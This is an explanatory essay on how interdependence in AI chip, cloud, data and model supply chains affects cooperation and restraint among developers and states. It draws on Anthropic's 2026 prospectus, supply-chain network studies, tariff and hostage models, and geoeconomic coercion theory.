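# How interdependence in AI chip, data and model supply chains affects cooperation and restraint among developers

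## What AI developers share and how they can protect themselves from one another

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make only some of what they need. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors train their models on chips that few firms can design and fewer can manufacture, often in another company's data centres, and they buy some of their training data. Some suppliers are also rivals. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it for customers through its Gemini models. States also depend on one another, because the most advanced chips need the work of firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If this trade stops, both sides may lose, but a supplier that nobody can replace can also use its position to put pressure on customers.

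Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. A foundation model is a large, expensive model that its developer or others can adapt to many uses. Applications, such as chatbots and coding tools, run on foundation models. The largest companies work in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, holds huge amounts of user data, trains models and sells the products that use them.

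### One model, from chip to product

Anthropic's Claude models are a convenient example because the company had to describe its suppliers to investors when it applied for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. The descriptions are in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Developers of models like Claude rely on chips designed by other companies. Training requires enormous numbers of simple calculations done in parallel, and chips that specialise in this are called AI accelerators. Anthropic trains Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, a US chip company. Nvidia is by far the largest designer, with over 80% of the market for graphics processors used in AI, according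 to estimates in the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Its customers also find it hard to switch because their programmers work in CUDA, the software environment that comes with Nvidia's chips. Chip designers in turn rely on suppliers of design software, a market in which three firms (Cadence, Synopsys and Arm) hold a combined share of more than 60%.

Google and Nvidia don't manufacture their own chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Google's TPUs, as ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* notes, and nearly all the competing chips. Its management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. TSMC needs machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. ASML gets its optics from the German firm Zeiss.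 Another small group of companies makes the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and SK Hynix of South Korea has more than half of that market. Anthropic lists its dependence on TSMC as a risk to its business, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, and says natural disasters, power failures, trade restrictions and tension with China could interrupt the supply.

Anthropic mostly rents the data centres where the finished chips are installed. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that it has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, Amazon $110 billion through 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Between May and October 2026, it also agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up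 to $567 billion on computing capacity*. SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026, so here too Anthropic rents from a competitor. In all, Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Developers get training data in several ways. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that Scale AI, which prepares and labels data, has worked for four competitors, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The discussion site Reddit licenses its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI under contracts that expire in 2027. Developers also take material without a contract. In January 2026, music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had illegally downloaded more than 20,000 songs.

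Anthropic trains the base model itself, and from this stage on, other companies also depend on Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers, bill them, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the three cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Software companies such as Salesforce put Claude inside their own products. A developer can also build on a competitor's model without being a customer, by adapting published weights or training on the model's outputs.

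### The shape of the network

Claude's suppliers are a small part of a much larger network, which Cen and colleagues set out to map. They began with 36 model developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. For every month since November 2022, their program searched Google for each developer's name with words such as "partnership" or "investment". A language model then extracted from the pages who supplied, financed, owned or worked with whom. By October 2026 this had produced more than 13,000 documents. The researchers merged different names for the same organisation and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. Repeated reports of the same kind of tie between two organisations in one month count once.

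The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², measures concentration here by adding up the squares of each company's share of the established ties between companies. When n companies each have the same share, H is 1/n, so 1/H is the number of companies with equal shares that would give the same concentration.

| Part of the network | Companies | Ties held by the top 10% of companies | Equivalent number of equal companies (1/H) |
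|---|---|---|---|
| All ties between companies | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

Hardware is the most concentrated of these parts and data the least. Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations by how far upstream they are, meaning how much they supply to others compared with what they receive. TSMC ranked highest, while government agencies and corporate buyers such as Uber were near the bottom.

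These counts of ties are a poor measure of dependence, because a pilot project announced in a press release counts as much as a contract for a million chips. TSMC is the clearest case. The researchers sorted the hardware companies into clusters of frequent partners and counted each company's links to firms outside its own cluster. TSMC had 27, compared with 165 for Nvidia and 46 for Microsoft. That put it eighth, although almost every AI accelerator in the world passes through its factories. The evidence for the ties is also limited. The search was in English and favoured companies around large model developers, about four-fifths of the ties rest on a single document, and confidentiality clauses hide much of what companies agree with each other, as Cen (2025) remarked in a talk, *AI Supply Chains*. The extraction seems sound. Of 50 entries that the researchers checked by hand, 45 were right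 in every field, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. The map is therefore a good guide to who deals with whom, but other evidence is needed to estimate how much harm a break between them would do.

An earlier study, *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024), covered fewer companies and assessed each one individually. It examined all 300 possible pairs among 25 large companies, excluding China. Aguirre sorted the companies into five markets and identified those at the frontier of each. Lithography, the printing step that ASML dominates, had one frontier company, and chip manufacture had one or two. Chip design had two, Google and Nvidia, but only Nvidia sold its chips to anyone who wanted to buy them. Nine of the 25 companies were active in more than one market. Many of the developers had partnerships with cloud companies, often with exclusive terms or a minority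 stake.

The upstream end of the supply chain has changed little since 2024, but developers now have more choice of chips and cloud providers. In 2024 Aguirre ranked Amazon's chips behind the leading ones and described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Anthropic now trains Claude on Amazon's chips, and OpenAI also offers its models through Google's cloud.

### Mutual and one-sided dependence

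Interdependence here means that each side would lose something significant if the exchange between them stopped, though the losses need not be equal. Anthropic and its three cloud providers are interdependent in this sense. Anthropic would lose much of its computing power and the channel for almost half its sales. The providers would lose a customer that has promised them about $270 billion in total, along with their fees on sales of Claude, and Amazon would also put at risk the value of its roughly 9% stake in Anthropic. Anthropic probably depends on the providers more than they depend on it, since they have other customers for their chips and their own models to sell. But losing any one provider would hurt Anthropic less than losing all three, because it has built software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips.

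Most of Anthropic's business customers, by contrast, are in a one-sided dependence, in which only the customer would suffer much if the relationship ended. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. At that pace, a customer who spends $100,000 accounts for about three millionths of Anthropic's revenue, so losing that customer would barely affect the company, while losing access might seriously disrupt the customer. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, the technology chief of a software firm, recalls in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*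 that teams which had planned for a supplier's sudden disappearance barely felt it and that "everyone else had to scramble".

### What companies and states can do

A self-protective measure is one that shields a company or state from a rival but reduces exchange. Companies have three main ones.

The bluntest way for a supplier to hurt a rival that depends on it is to refuse supply. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose basic chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors license, the US Federal Trade Commission objected that Nvidia could then withhold the designs from them, and the deal collapsed. A supplier can also hurt a rival without cancelling its contract. Anthropic warns its investors that cloud companies might favour their own models in price, placement or access to computing power.

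A company can also restrict access to something it used to leave open. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers on its standard plans run Claude through other firms' tools, so users of popular tools such as OpenClaw had to pay extra. Reddit similarly began to require a licence for any commercial use of its data.

Making one's own input is slower and much more expensive. Google did it with its TPUs, and Anthropic is attempting a version of it with Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease computing capacity for itself while other firms provide the buildings and electricity and run the data centres. The stated aim is to rely less on suppliers that compete with it, and the lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will still depend on others for the chips, which will in all likelihood come from TSMC.

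States can use tariffs (taxes on imports), export controls (legal restrictions on selling or transferring goods, technology or services abroad) and subsidies for domestic production. The US limits on sales of advanced chips to China are the best-known export controls in this field. State support for domestic production predates the AI industry. Morris Chang, for example, founded TSMC in 1987 with the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips.

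It is often hard to tell whether a company is taking a given step to protect itself. Anthropic says that spreading its work over several kinds of chip lowers its costs as well as its dependence on any one supplier, and a company might do the same with no rival in mind. Counting new factories or in-house chips will therefore overstate how much companies are doing to protect themselves.

### Two kinds of restraint

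A company shows restraint over supplies when it could take a measure to protect itself but does not, and restraint in development when it accepts a slower pace, or more safety work, than competition alone would produce. People who hope that shared supply chains will calm the competition in AI can easily confuse the two, which may even work against each other. SpaceX, for example, could keep all its Nvidia chips for xAI. Renting some of them to Anthropic is restraint over supplies, but it probably lets a competitor train more models, sooner. If SpaceX ended the contract, Anthropic might have to slow down, but this would not be restraint because Anthropic would not have chosen the slower pace.

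Anthropic has larger contracts with its competitors than most AI developers do. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will slow the development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. This is one commentator's reading of one company's filing and proves nothing general, but it is enough to show that close commercial ties don't necessarily lead to a slower pace. Similarly, a finding that countries with shared production put fewer tariffs on each other would be evidence about supplies, and would give no reason to think that AI companies test their models for longer.

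The first question is whether interdependence makes self-protective measures less attractive to AI developers and their governments. The second is whether any restraint over supplies extends to AI development. One view on the first question is that interdependence discourages such measures because whoever cuts off a rival also hurts itself. An opposing view is that dependence invites coercion, and that those who feel exposed respond by building their own substitutes. A third view is that the result depends on whether the parties have alternatives, how evenly the losses would fall, and whether they expect the exchange to last.

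## The view that shared supply chains discourage self-protection

A tariff can hurt companies in the country that imposes it. Suppose American firms sell parts to a foreign factory that sells finished machines in the United States. If a US tariff forces the factory to accept lower prices for its machines, it will probably pay less for its American parts too. The argument that interdependence discourages self-protective measures generalises from examples like this one. The more a country or company earns from a rival's success, the more it loses by harming the rival.

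### Why shared production lowers the best tariff

Blanchard, Bown and Johnson (2026) model this idea mathematically in *Global Value Chains and Trade Policy*. They examine who earns the money from goods made in global value chains, in which firms in several countries each carry out a stage of production. A country's value-added content is the part of a product's value earned by that country's workers and firms, wherever the last stage takes place.

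In the simplest version, two countries, Home and Foreign, make the same product, and each uses specialised inputs from both countries. Home imports some of the product and sets the tariff that makes its own people best off, while Foreign practises free trade. Home's market is large enough that its tariff raises the product's price at home and lowers it abroad.

Home would have a reason to set a tariff even if no inputs crossed the border. Foreign producers who can't easily sell elsewhere respond to a tariff by lowering their prices, so Home gets its imports more cheaply, but it also loses some worthwhile trade. The tariff that best balances these effects is 1/e, where e is the percentage by which Foreign's exports fall when the price its producers receive falls by 1%.

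Shared production makes the tariff less attractive in two ways. The lower price abroad reduces the income of Home's own firms that supply Foreign's producers. At home, consumers pay more, and Home's producers pass part of what they gain to their foreign suppliers, so that some of the benefit of protection leaves the country. The best tariff becomes:

optimal tariff = (1/e) × (1 − a·D − b·F/|λ|)

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
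|---|---|---|
| e | Percentage change in Foreign's exports when the foreign price changes by 1% | 5 |
| D | Income of Home's firms from supplying Foreign's producers, divided by the value of Home's imports at the foreign price | 0.2 |
| a | Percentage change in that income when the foreign price changes by 1% | 1 |
| F | Income of Foreign's firms from supplying Home's producers, divided by the value of Home's imports at the home price | 0.1 |
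| b | Percentage change in that income when the home price changes by 1% | 1 |
| λ | Change in the foreign price divided by the change in the home price when the tariff changes (negative, because the prices move in opposite directions) | −0.5 |

With these made-up numbers, the best tariff without shared production is 1/5, or 20%. With shared production, it is (1/5) × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1/0.5) = 12%. F is only half as large as D but lowers the tariff by the same amount, because the home price rises by a dollar for every 50 cents that the foreign price falls. Home therefore pays foreign suppliers a lot more in return for a small discount on its imports.

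The formula follows from a simple condition: at the best tariff, raising it slightly makes Home neither better nor worse off. Write t for the tariff, M for the quantity of imports, p for the price at home, p* for the price abroad, and d for a small change. Then:

t·p*·dM − M·dp* + a·D·M·dp* − b·F·M·dp = 0

The terms are, in order, the loss from reduced trade, the gain from cheaper imports, the lost income of Home's suppliers and the extra payments to foreign suppliers. The definition of e gives dM = e·M·dp*/p*. Substituting this and dividing by M·dp* gives the formula.

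D covers all the inputs that Home supplies to Foreign's industry, including those in products that Foreign sells to its own consumers or to third countries, because the lower price affects them all. D can therefore exceed 1. F matters even to a country too small to affect world prices, since its tariff still raises its domestic prices.

The predicted tariff is lower, but usually not zero. In the example, D would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.8 before Home wanted no tariff at all. One self-protective measure can also make the next more attractive. If Home's firms stopped supplying Foreign and nothing else changed, D would fall to zero and the best tariff would go back up to 16%. Similarly, when Blanchard and colleagues simulate the G7 countries no longer sending inputs to China, the G7's best tariffs on Chinese goods rise.

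The argument depends on suppliers' incomes following the price of the finished product in the country where they sell their inputs. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this link can fail when suppliers easily switch between customers. A tariff might then raise domestic production so much that domestic suppliers gain more at home than they lose abroad. Their model also gives no general prediction for tariffs on inputs. In its simplest version, the country setting the tariff would tax away everything that foreign suppliers earn. In more realistic versions, the result depends on factors such as whether domestic inputs can replace foreign ones. This is a serious limitation for AI, where governments fight mainly over inputs, and the model also leaves out export restrictions.

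### American content in a Chinese model

Some AI disputes do resemble the model. For example, if the United States taxed the use of Chinese AI services that run on Nvidia chips, the Chinese developers would be the foreign producers, and Nvidia's earnings from them would be the American content, D. If those developers lost customers because of the tax, they would buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would lose sales too.

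But Nvidia can switch to other customers. Users who left a Chinese AI service might move to an American one, whose developer would then need more chips, quite possibly from Nvidia. As long as buyers want more chips than Nvidia can deliver, it may lose almost nothing. Chinese AI could therefore have a lot of American content without giving Washington much reason to hold back.

Almost every American AI product has foreign content. If the United States taxed foreign-designed AI chips to help Nvidia, and Nvidia could then charge more, part of the gain would probably go abroad, to the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

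The same reasoning applies between companies, with some adjustment. Google's content in Claude consists of the rent Anthropic pays for computing power and the fees Google keeps when it sells Claude to its cloud customers. If Google cut the price of Gemini to take customers from Claude, its fees would fall at once, but it would still collect most of the rent because Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. In the formula, D is large but a is close to zero for the rent, at least until the contract ends or Anthropic can't pay. A fixed contract therefore gives Google less reason to limit its competition with Claude than the size of the contract suggests. It gives Google a much stronger reason not to cut off Anthropic's computing power, since the payments would presumably stop.

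Amazon's position is a little different because it also owns about 9% of Anthropic. It loses money when Anthropic's value falls, regardless of the terms of the rental contract, but it bears only a small part of the total loss.

### Mutual hostages

In the tariff model, Home holds back because of what it already earns from Foreign. Companies can also make themselves vulnerable on purpose so that a partner will trust them. Rulers once exchanged hostages for this reason, and Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that businesses do something similar when they trade. He worked out the details in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

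Williamson starts with a supplier that has to buy equipment useful for only one customer. If the customer cancels, the supplier loses the investment. A court might award compensation, but long contracts never cover everything that can happen, and he thought companies mostly settle such problems themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows why a customer might volunteer a hostage. The supplier spends $10 on special equipment in advance and needs another $30 to make the product. The customer learns only later what the product is worth to it, with every value from $0 to $100 equally likely. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge $50 to break even on average, and the customer cancels half the time. Some of those cancellations are wasteful because the product is worth more to the customer than the $30 needed to make it. If the customer instead promises to pay $10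 whenever it cancels, the supplier can break even at a price of $40. The customer then cancels only when the product is worth less than $30, and its average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50, even after the cancellation payments.

Anthropic's contracts with its cloud providers have much the same structure. Anthropic promises to pay for capacity it may never use, and so takes on much of the provider's risk of building a data centre for a customer who then leaves.

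A payment of this kind protects only the supplier, and a dishonest supplier could provoke a cancellation to collect the money or exaggerate how much it had invested. Williamson therefore saw an advantage in two-way trade, in which each company buys from the other and invests in equipment that is worth much less without the other's orders. Neither gives the other a payment that could be seized, but both lose if the trade ends.

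In his example, a product costs 1 to make and sells for 2. A buyer who values it at slightly less than 2 would refuse delivery, though the product would still be worth making. The buyer would accept if refusing also meant losing a sale of its own that earns it 1.

A side that holds a hostage may not carry out its threat to harm it if doing so brings no benefit. This is much less of a problem in two-way trade, because the equipment loses its value once the orders stop, without anyone having to punish anyone.

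Williamson applied the argument to rivals as well. Oil companies regularly supplied fuel to one another under exchange agreements, and in 1973 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the largest companies, claiming that these agreements made them depend on each other and helped them avoid competing. Williamson thought that regulators had overlooked an innocent explanation, but he limited his defence to cases in which both companies have specialised investments at risk. The Commission's worry also applies to AI. Developers that show restraint because they depend on each other may also avoid competing on price, which would hurt their customers.

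A hostage in the AI supply chain is an investment that would lose its value if a particular relationship ended. The size of a contract is a poor guide to whether it creates one. Google's data centres for Anthropic would be a hostage if nobody else wanted the space, but while computing power is scarce, Google could rent them to another developer or use them for Gemini. Anthropic has invested in software that runs on Google's chips, but it can move work to other companies' chips. A sudden break would still hurt both companies.

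ASML and TSMC come closer to Williamson's description. TSMC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines from anyone else, and ASML can sell them only to the few companies able to make advanced chips. But the two companies don't compete, so neither has much to gain from harming the other. AI competitors, whose restraint matters more here, seem to have given each other weaker hostages.

Investments that can't be undone may also serve as threats. Williamson distinguished commitments, which support an exchange, from threats, which a company makes to gain an advantage over a rival, and noted that both usually involve such investments. By building a huge data centre, a company might reassure a customer that it will deliver, but it might equally warn competitors that they will never catch up.

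### Companies that lobby for open trade

Governments impose tariffs and export controls, but companies bear much of the cost and can lobby against them. A company that buys parts from China has a reason to oppose tariffs on those parts, and its American customers may too. If enough companies in the supply chain object, or don't ask for protection, governments will find these measures harder to adopt.

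Blanchard and colleagues include this in a fuller version of their model, where the government gives extra weight w to the income of home firms that supply foreign producers. The term a·D in the formula then becomes (1 + w)·a·D. If w is 1 in the earlier example, the best tariff falls from 12% to 8%. The actual effect of lobbying could be much larger, since Blanchard and colleagues needed a weight of 9 to reproduce the tariff patterns they observed. Home companies that make the finished product also lobby, and their influence raises the tariff. Any influence that foreign suppliers have in Home's politics raises it too, because a government that cares about their income minds less if they receive part of the gain from protection.

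Kalyanpur's *How Supply-Chains changed International Lobbying* surveys research on how shared supply chains discourage self-protection in practice, including by making companies less likely to seek tariffs. American companies can petition for tariffs on goods that foreign competitors sell at unfairly low prices, but a petition needs the support of 25% of the industry. J. Bradford Jensen and colleagues (2015) found that companies with production abroad are less likely to file one, since the tariff might hit their own subsidiaries. As more companies move part of their production abroad, the remaining ones find it harder to reach 25%.

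Companies can also lobby together. During the US–China trade war, more than 170 clothing and footwear brands, including Nike, jointly opposed tariffs, although an industry with so many workers might be expected to want protection. Zhang (2025) found that American companies that share foreign suppliers are more likely to lobby on the same bill and to hire the same lobbying firm. Companies have a stronger motive to lobby together when their suppliers are specialised, because replacing those suppliers takes time and money.

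But companies that share a supply chain don't always become allies. Most of the European solar industry opposed tariffs on Chinese panels, according to Meckling and Hughes (2018), but the European Commission sided with the companies that wanted them. The industry had split into panel makers, component makers and installers with different interests. In negotiations over North American trade, Xerox lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors with overseas suppliers, while Canon wanted looser ones. Ties to a rival country can also weaken a company's lobbying. Eldes and colleagues (2025) examined 52,746 requests for exemptions from US tariffs on China and found that large companies that lobbied generally did better, except those with Chinese subsidiaries.

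Nvidia is the AI company whose position most clearly resembles Nike's, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that it should be free to sell advanced chips to China. Nvidia's American customers have less reason to lobby for this, because when chips are scarce, every chip that goes to a Chinese developer is one that an American developer can't have. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Anthropic as a leading supporter of tighter controls. Anthropic's stated reason is that the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in computing power. Whatever part commercial motives play, Anthropic depends on Nvidia's chips but has not come to support Nvidia's trade policy. Clothing brands lobbied together because the tariffs would have raised costs for all of them, whereas a limit on chip exports may well lower costs for American buyers.

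### Keeping China on American chips

Huang offers the most prominent argument for continuing to share part of the AI supply chain with China. In early 2026, the US government allowed Nvidia to sell Chinese buyers its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. One of the conditions was that supply in the United States was adequate. Nvidia stopped these shipments in November, but ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang still defended sales to China before Congress in December.

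He told lawmakers that restricting sales of American chips to China can give Huawei, the main Chinese competitor, "a protected home market" where it can grow and develop its own standards, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*. He compares this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States made the mistake of giving up its leadership. He argues that Chinese developers will remain dependent on American technology if they keep using Nvidia's chips. *I take full responsibility*, Huang's statement to House members on 1 December, adds that when American technology sets the global standard, the US government has more power over who gets the most advanced version.

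Huang doesn't want unlimited sales. Two days later, in written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America should always get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Nvidia also has a lot of money at stake. In 2025 Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He would therefore have reason to argue that chip sales give Washington influence even if he doubted it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

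Rhodium Group describes a wider group of technology figures who, like him, expect tighter controls to speed up China's move to its own chips and are betting that continued dependence will give the United States leverage. They also tend to play down recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, which they see as another step in normal development. If a few months' lead in automated AI research could decide the competition, leverage that takes years to build would come too late.

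Under Huang's policy, the United States would show restraint by selling chips that it could withhold. But his aim is one-sided dependence, in which China needs American chips and Washington decides how many it gets. The United States would sell now partly to have a stronger threat later. In the tariff model and Williamson's account of hostages, by contrast, both sides show restraint because both would lose otherwise.

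The sales might still create some mutual dependence. The more Nvidia earned in China, the more it would lose from a ban, and the harder it would presumably lobby against one. That would restrain Washington, but it would also weaken the leverage Huang promises, because China would have less reason to believe an American threat to cut off sales. If Nvidia could easily sell the same chips to someone else, the threat would stay believable, but Washington would have little reason for restraint. Chip sales probably cannot provide both strong leverage and strong mutual restraint.

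At an event in London in October 2026, Huang also said that the US and China "absolutely must work with each other" because AI will be powerful and potentially dangerous, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Says US ‘Absolutely Must’ Work With China* reports. That reason would be just as good if Nvidia sold nothing in China.

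## The view that dependence invites coercion and self-reliance

A country that gains a lot from trade has a reason not to endanger it. But its trading partner can threaten to end the trade unless the country makes concessions. A country that expects such a threat may prefer to buy less and give up some of the gains.

### Trade as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a large country can gain power over smaller ones by steering its trade towards them. Each small country comes to do much of its trade with the large country but accounts for little of the large country's trade. If one of these relationships ended, the small country would have to replace many of its customers and suppliers at once, and the large country only a few. The small country will therefore concede a lot to keep the trade going. *Putting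 Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) traces Hirschman's interest in the subject to the economic pressure that Germany put on its neighbours before the Second World War.

Hirschman accepted that trade makes both sides richer, but he doubted that free trade would make dependence harmless. Adam Smith had expected free trade to run through so many small channels that nobody would need to worry about losing one. To measure how far real trade was from this, Hirschman devised what is now called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which he applied to countries' trading partners rather than to companies. His remedy for dependence was to give an international institution some control over trade.

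Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many exchanges between two parties pass through a third. Banks in different countries, for example, send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. A state with authority over such a central point can deny others access to the network (the chokepoint effect) and gather information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Weaponised interdependence is their term for using a central position in either way. The state doesn't have to own the central point. For example, the United States often presses SWIFT to take part in US financial sanctions.

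Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that AI now fits this description, because everyone who wants to use it has to go through a few companies' models and the clouds that run them. They focus on users being denied access, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can also see a lot of what its customers do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. It could hardly have done so if the group had been running the model on the group's own computers. Anthropic used what it saw to stop an attack, but a government could demand the same information for other purposes.

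### What a dominant country can demand

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns these ideas into a mathematical model of a dominant country that can coordinate threats across several kinds of trade. The model assumes that courts can't enforce many international agreements. For example, a government that lets a foreign company build a mine can later seize the mine, and often only the fear of losing future business stops the government from doing so.

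Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 5 by seizing the mine and 3 by leaving it alone. It would seize the mine, so nobody builds it. Now suppose the dominant country, where the investor is based, also supplies this government with goods worth 6 and threatens to stop if the government seizes the mine. The government would then lose 9 to gain 5, so the company can safely invest. Clayton and colleagues call this a joint threat. Because the mine now gets built, the government is 3 better off, and the dominant country can demand something in return, such as a vote at the United Nations, as long as the government loses less than 3 by agreeing.

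Like Williamson's hostages, joint threats make trade possible between parties who don't trust each other. But with joint threats only one side makes demands, and meeting them can help that side much more than it hurts the other. The United States pressed European companies to stop buying network technology from Huawei. The technology becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, so every company that gave it up made it less attractive to the rest, including some that the United States couldn't pressure. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country adds value to the world economy by enforcing agreements but destroys it by distorting trade in its own favour.

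They argue that gains from trade also give suppliers leverage, in answer to the view that shared supply chains discourage self-protection. Large-scale production and specialisation make trade worthwhile, but they also leave customers with poor alternatives if a supplier cuts them off. The most a customer will give up to avoid a cutoff is the difference between what it has with the supplier and what it would have without that supplier. This difference grows with the customer's gains from the trade.

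Carrying out a threat also hurts the supplier, because it has to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price. In the tariff model, this kind of loss holds the country back. But if the customer gives in, the supplier avoids the loss. The loss matters mainly because it might make the customer think the supplier is bluffing. Clayton and colleagues note that a country that threatens many others has a reason to accept a loss in one dispute, since the others will then take its threats more seriously.

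### Why countries retreat further than any of them wants

The models also include the customers' response. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), governments first decide how much to support domestic suppliers and restrict foreign ones. The dominant country then makes its demands, and companies accept them or lose access to its products.

The main example is a payment system, which becomes more useful as more banks join. Suppose a country gets a benefit of 10 from its own system alone and 14 from also using the dominant country's system. Using the foreign system draws business away from the domestic one, which would then be worth only 8 if the country lost access to the foreign one. The dominant country can therefore demand 6, the difference between 14 and 8, in return for continued access.

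| Situation (invented numbers) | The country keeps | The dominant country takes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the foreign system, faces no demands | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Uses the foreign system, faces unlimited demands | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Bans the foreign system | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Uses the foreign system, faces demands of at most 1 | 13 | 1 | 14 |

A government that expects unlimited demands will ban the foreign system and keep 10 rather than 8. In the simplest version of the model, every government does this, and the dominant country ends up with no power. The more general version tends in the same direction but doesn't always go this far. Each country that leaves also makes the shared system less useful to the others, so they have less reason to stay. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Every country would have been better off if nobody had been able to make demands.

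The last row of the table shows how restraint can benefit the dominant country in the model. By promising to take only 1, it gains 1 instead of nothing, and its customers keep 13 instead of 10. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly as rules that a powerful country accepts because they keep others inside its network. But the promise works only if other countries believe it. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the US and Chinese governments have both become less committed to such rules, and that many countries are rethinking their dependence as a result.

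A dominant country can also try to stop alternatives from developing. In the model, it may want to subsidise its exports, because cheap imports discourage other countries from making the product themselves. Jensen Huang hopes that selling Nvidia's chips to China will have a similar effect. But if the Chinese government expects Washington to use China's dependence as leverage later, it has a reason to limit its purchases now and support domestic chips.

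In the model, self-protection helps only if a country can improve its alternatives by changing what it buys. Otherwise, the dominant country still takes the gains from trade, and buying less from it achieves nothing. AI chips probably meet this condition. Programmers learn the software that comes with popular chips, so each new Nvidia customer makes competitors' chips a little less attractive. The model's assumption of a single dominant country fits AI less well, because the United States and China each control inputs that the other needs.

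### Why power rises steeply near full control

A supplier's power depends on how much a customer's costs would rise without it. Economists often calculate this on the assumption that buyers switch between suppliers with the same ease whatever the prices. The measure of this ease is the elasticity of substitution, s. If s is 3 and one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others', its sales fall by about 3% relative to theirs. When a customer loses suppliers that received a share w of its spending on an input, the cost of the input multiplies by:

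(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

The formula comes from the cost of buying the best mix from all suppliers, which is P = (a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + …)^(1/(1−s)). Each p is a supplier's price, and each a reflects how useful its version of the input is. A supplier's share of spending is its term divided by the sum of all the terms. Removing suppliers with a combined share w therefore multiplies the sum by 1 − w, and raising 1 − w to the power 1/(1 − s) gives the formula.

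| Share of spending lost | Cost multiplier, s = 1.78 | Cost multiplier, s = 3 | Cost multiplier, s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 370 | 10 | 2.5 |

With s = 3, losing half of one's supply raises costs by about 40%, and losing 99% multiplies them by ten. If one supplier controls everything, losing it raises costs without limit. Clayton and colleagues apply the same formula to a country's foreign suppliers, with s = 1.78 for financial services and s = 6 for everything else.

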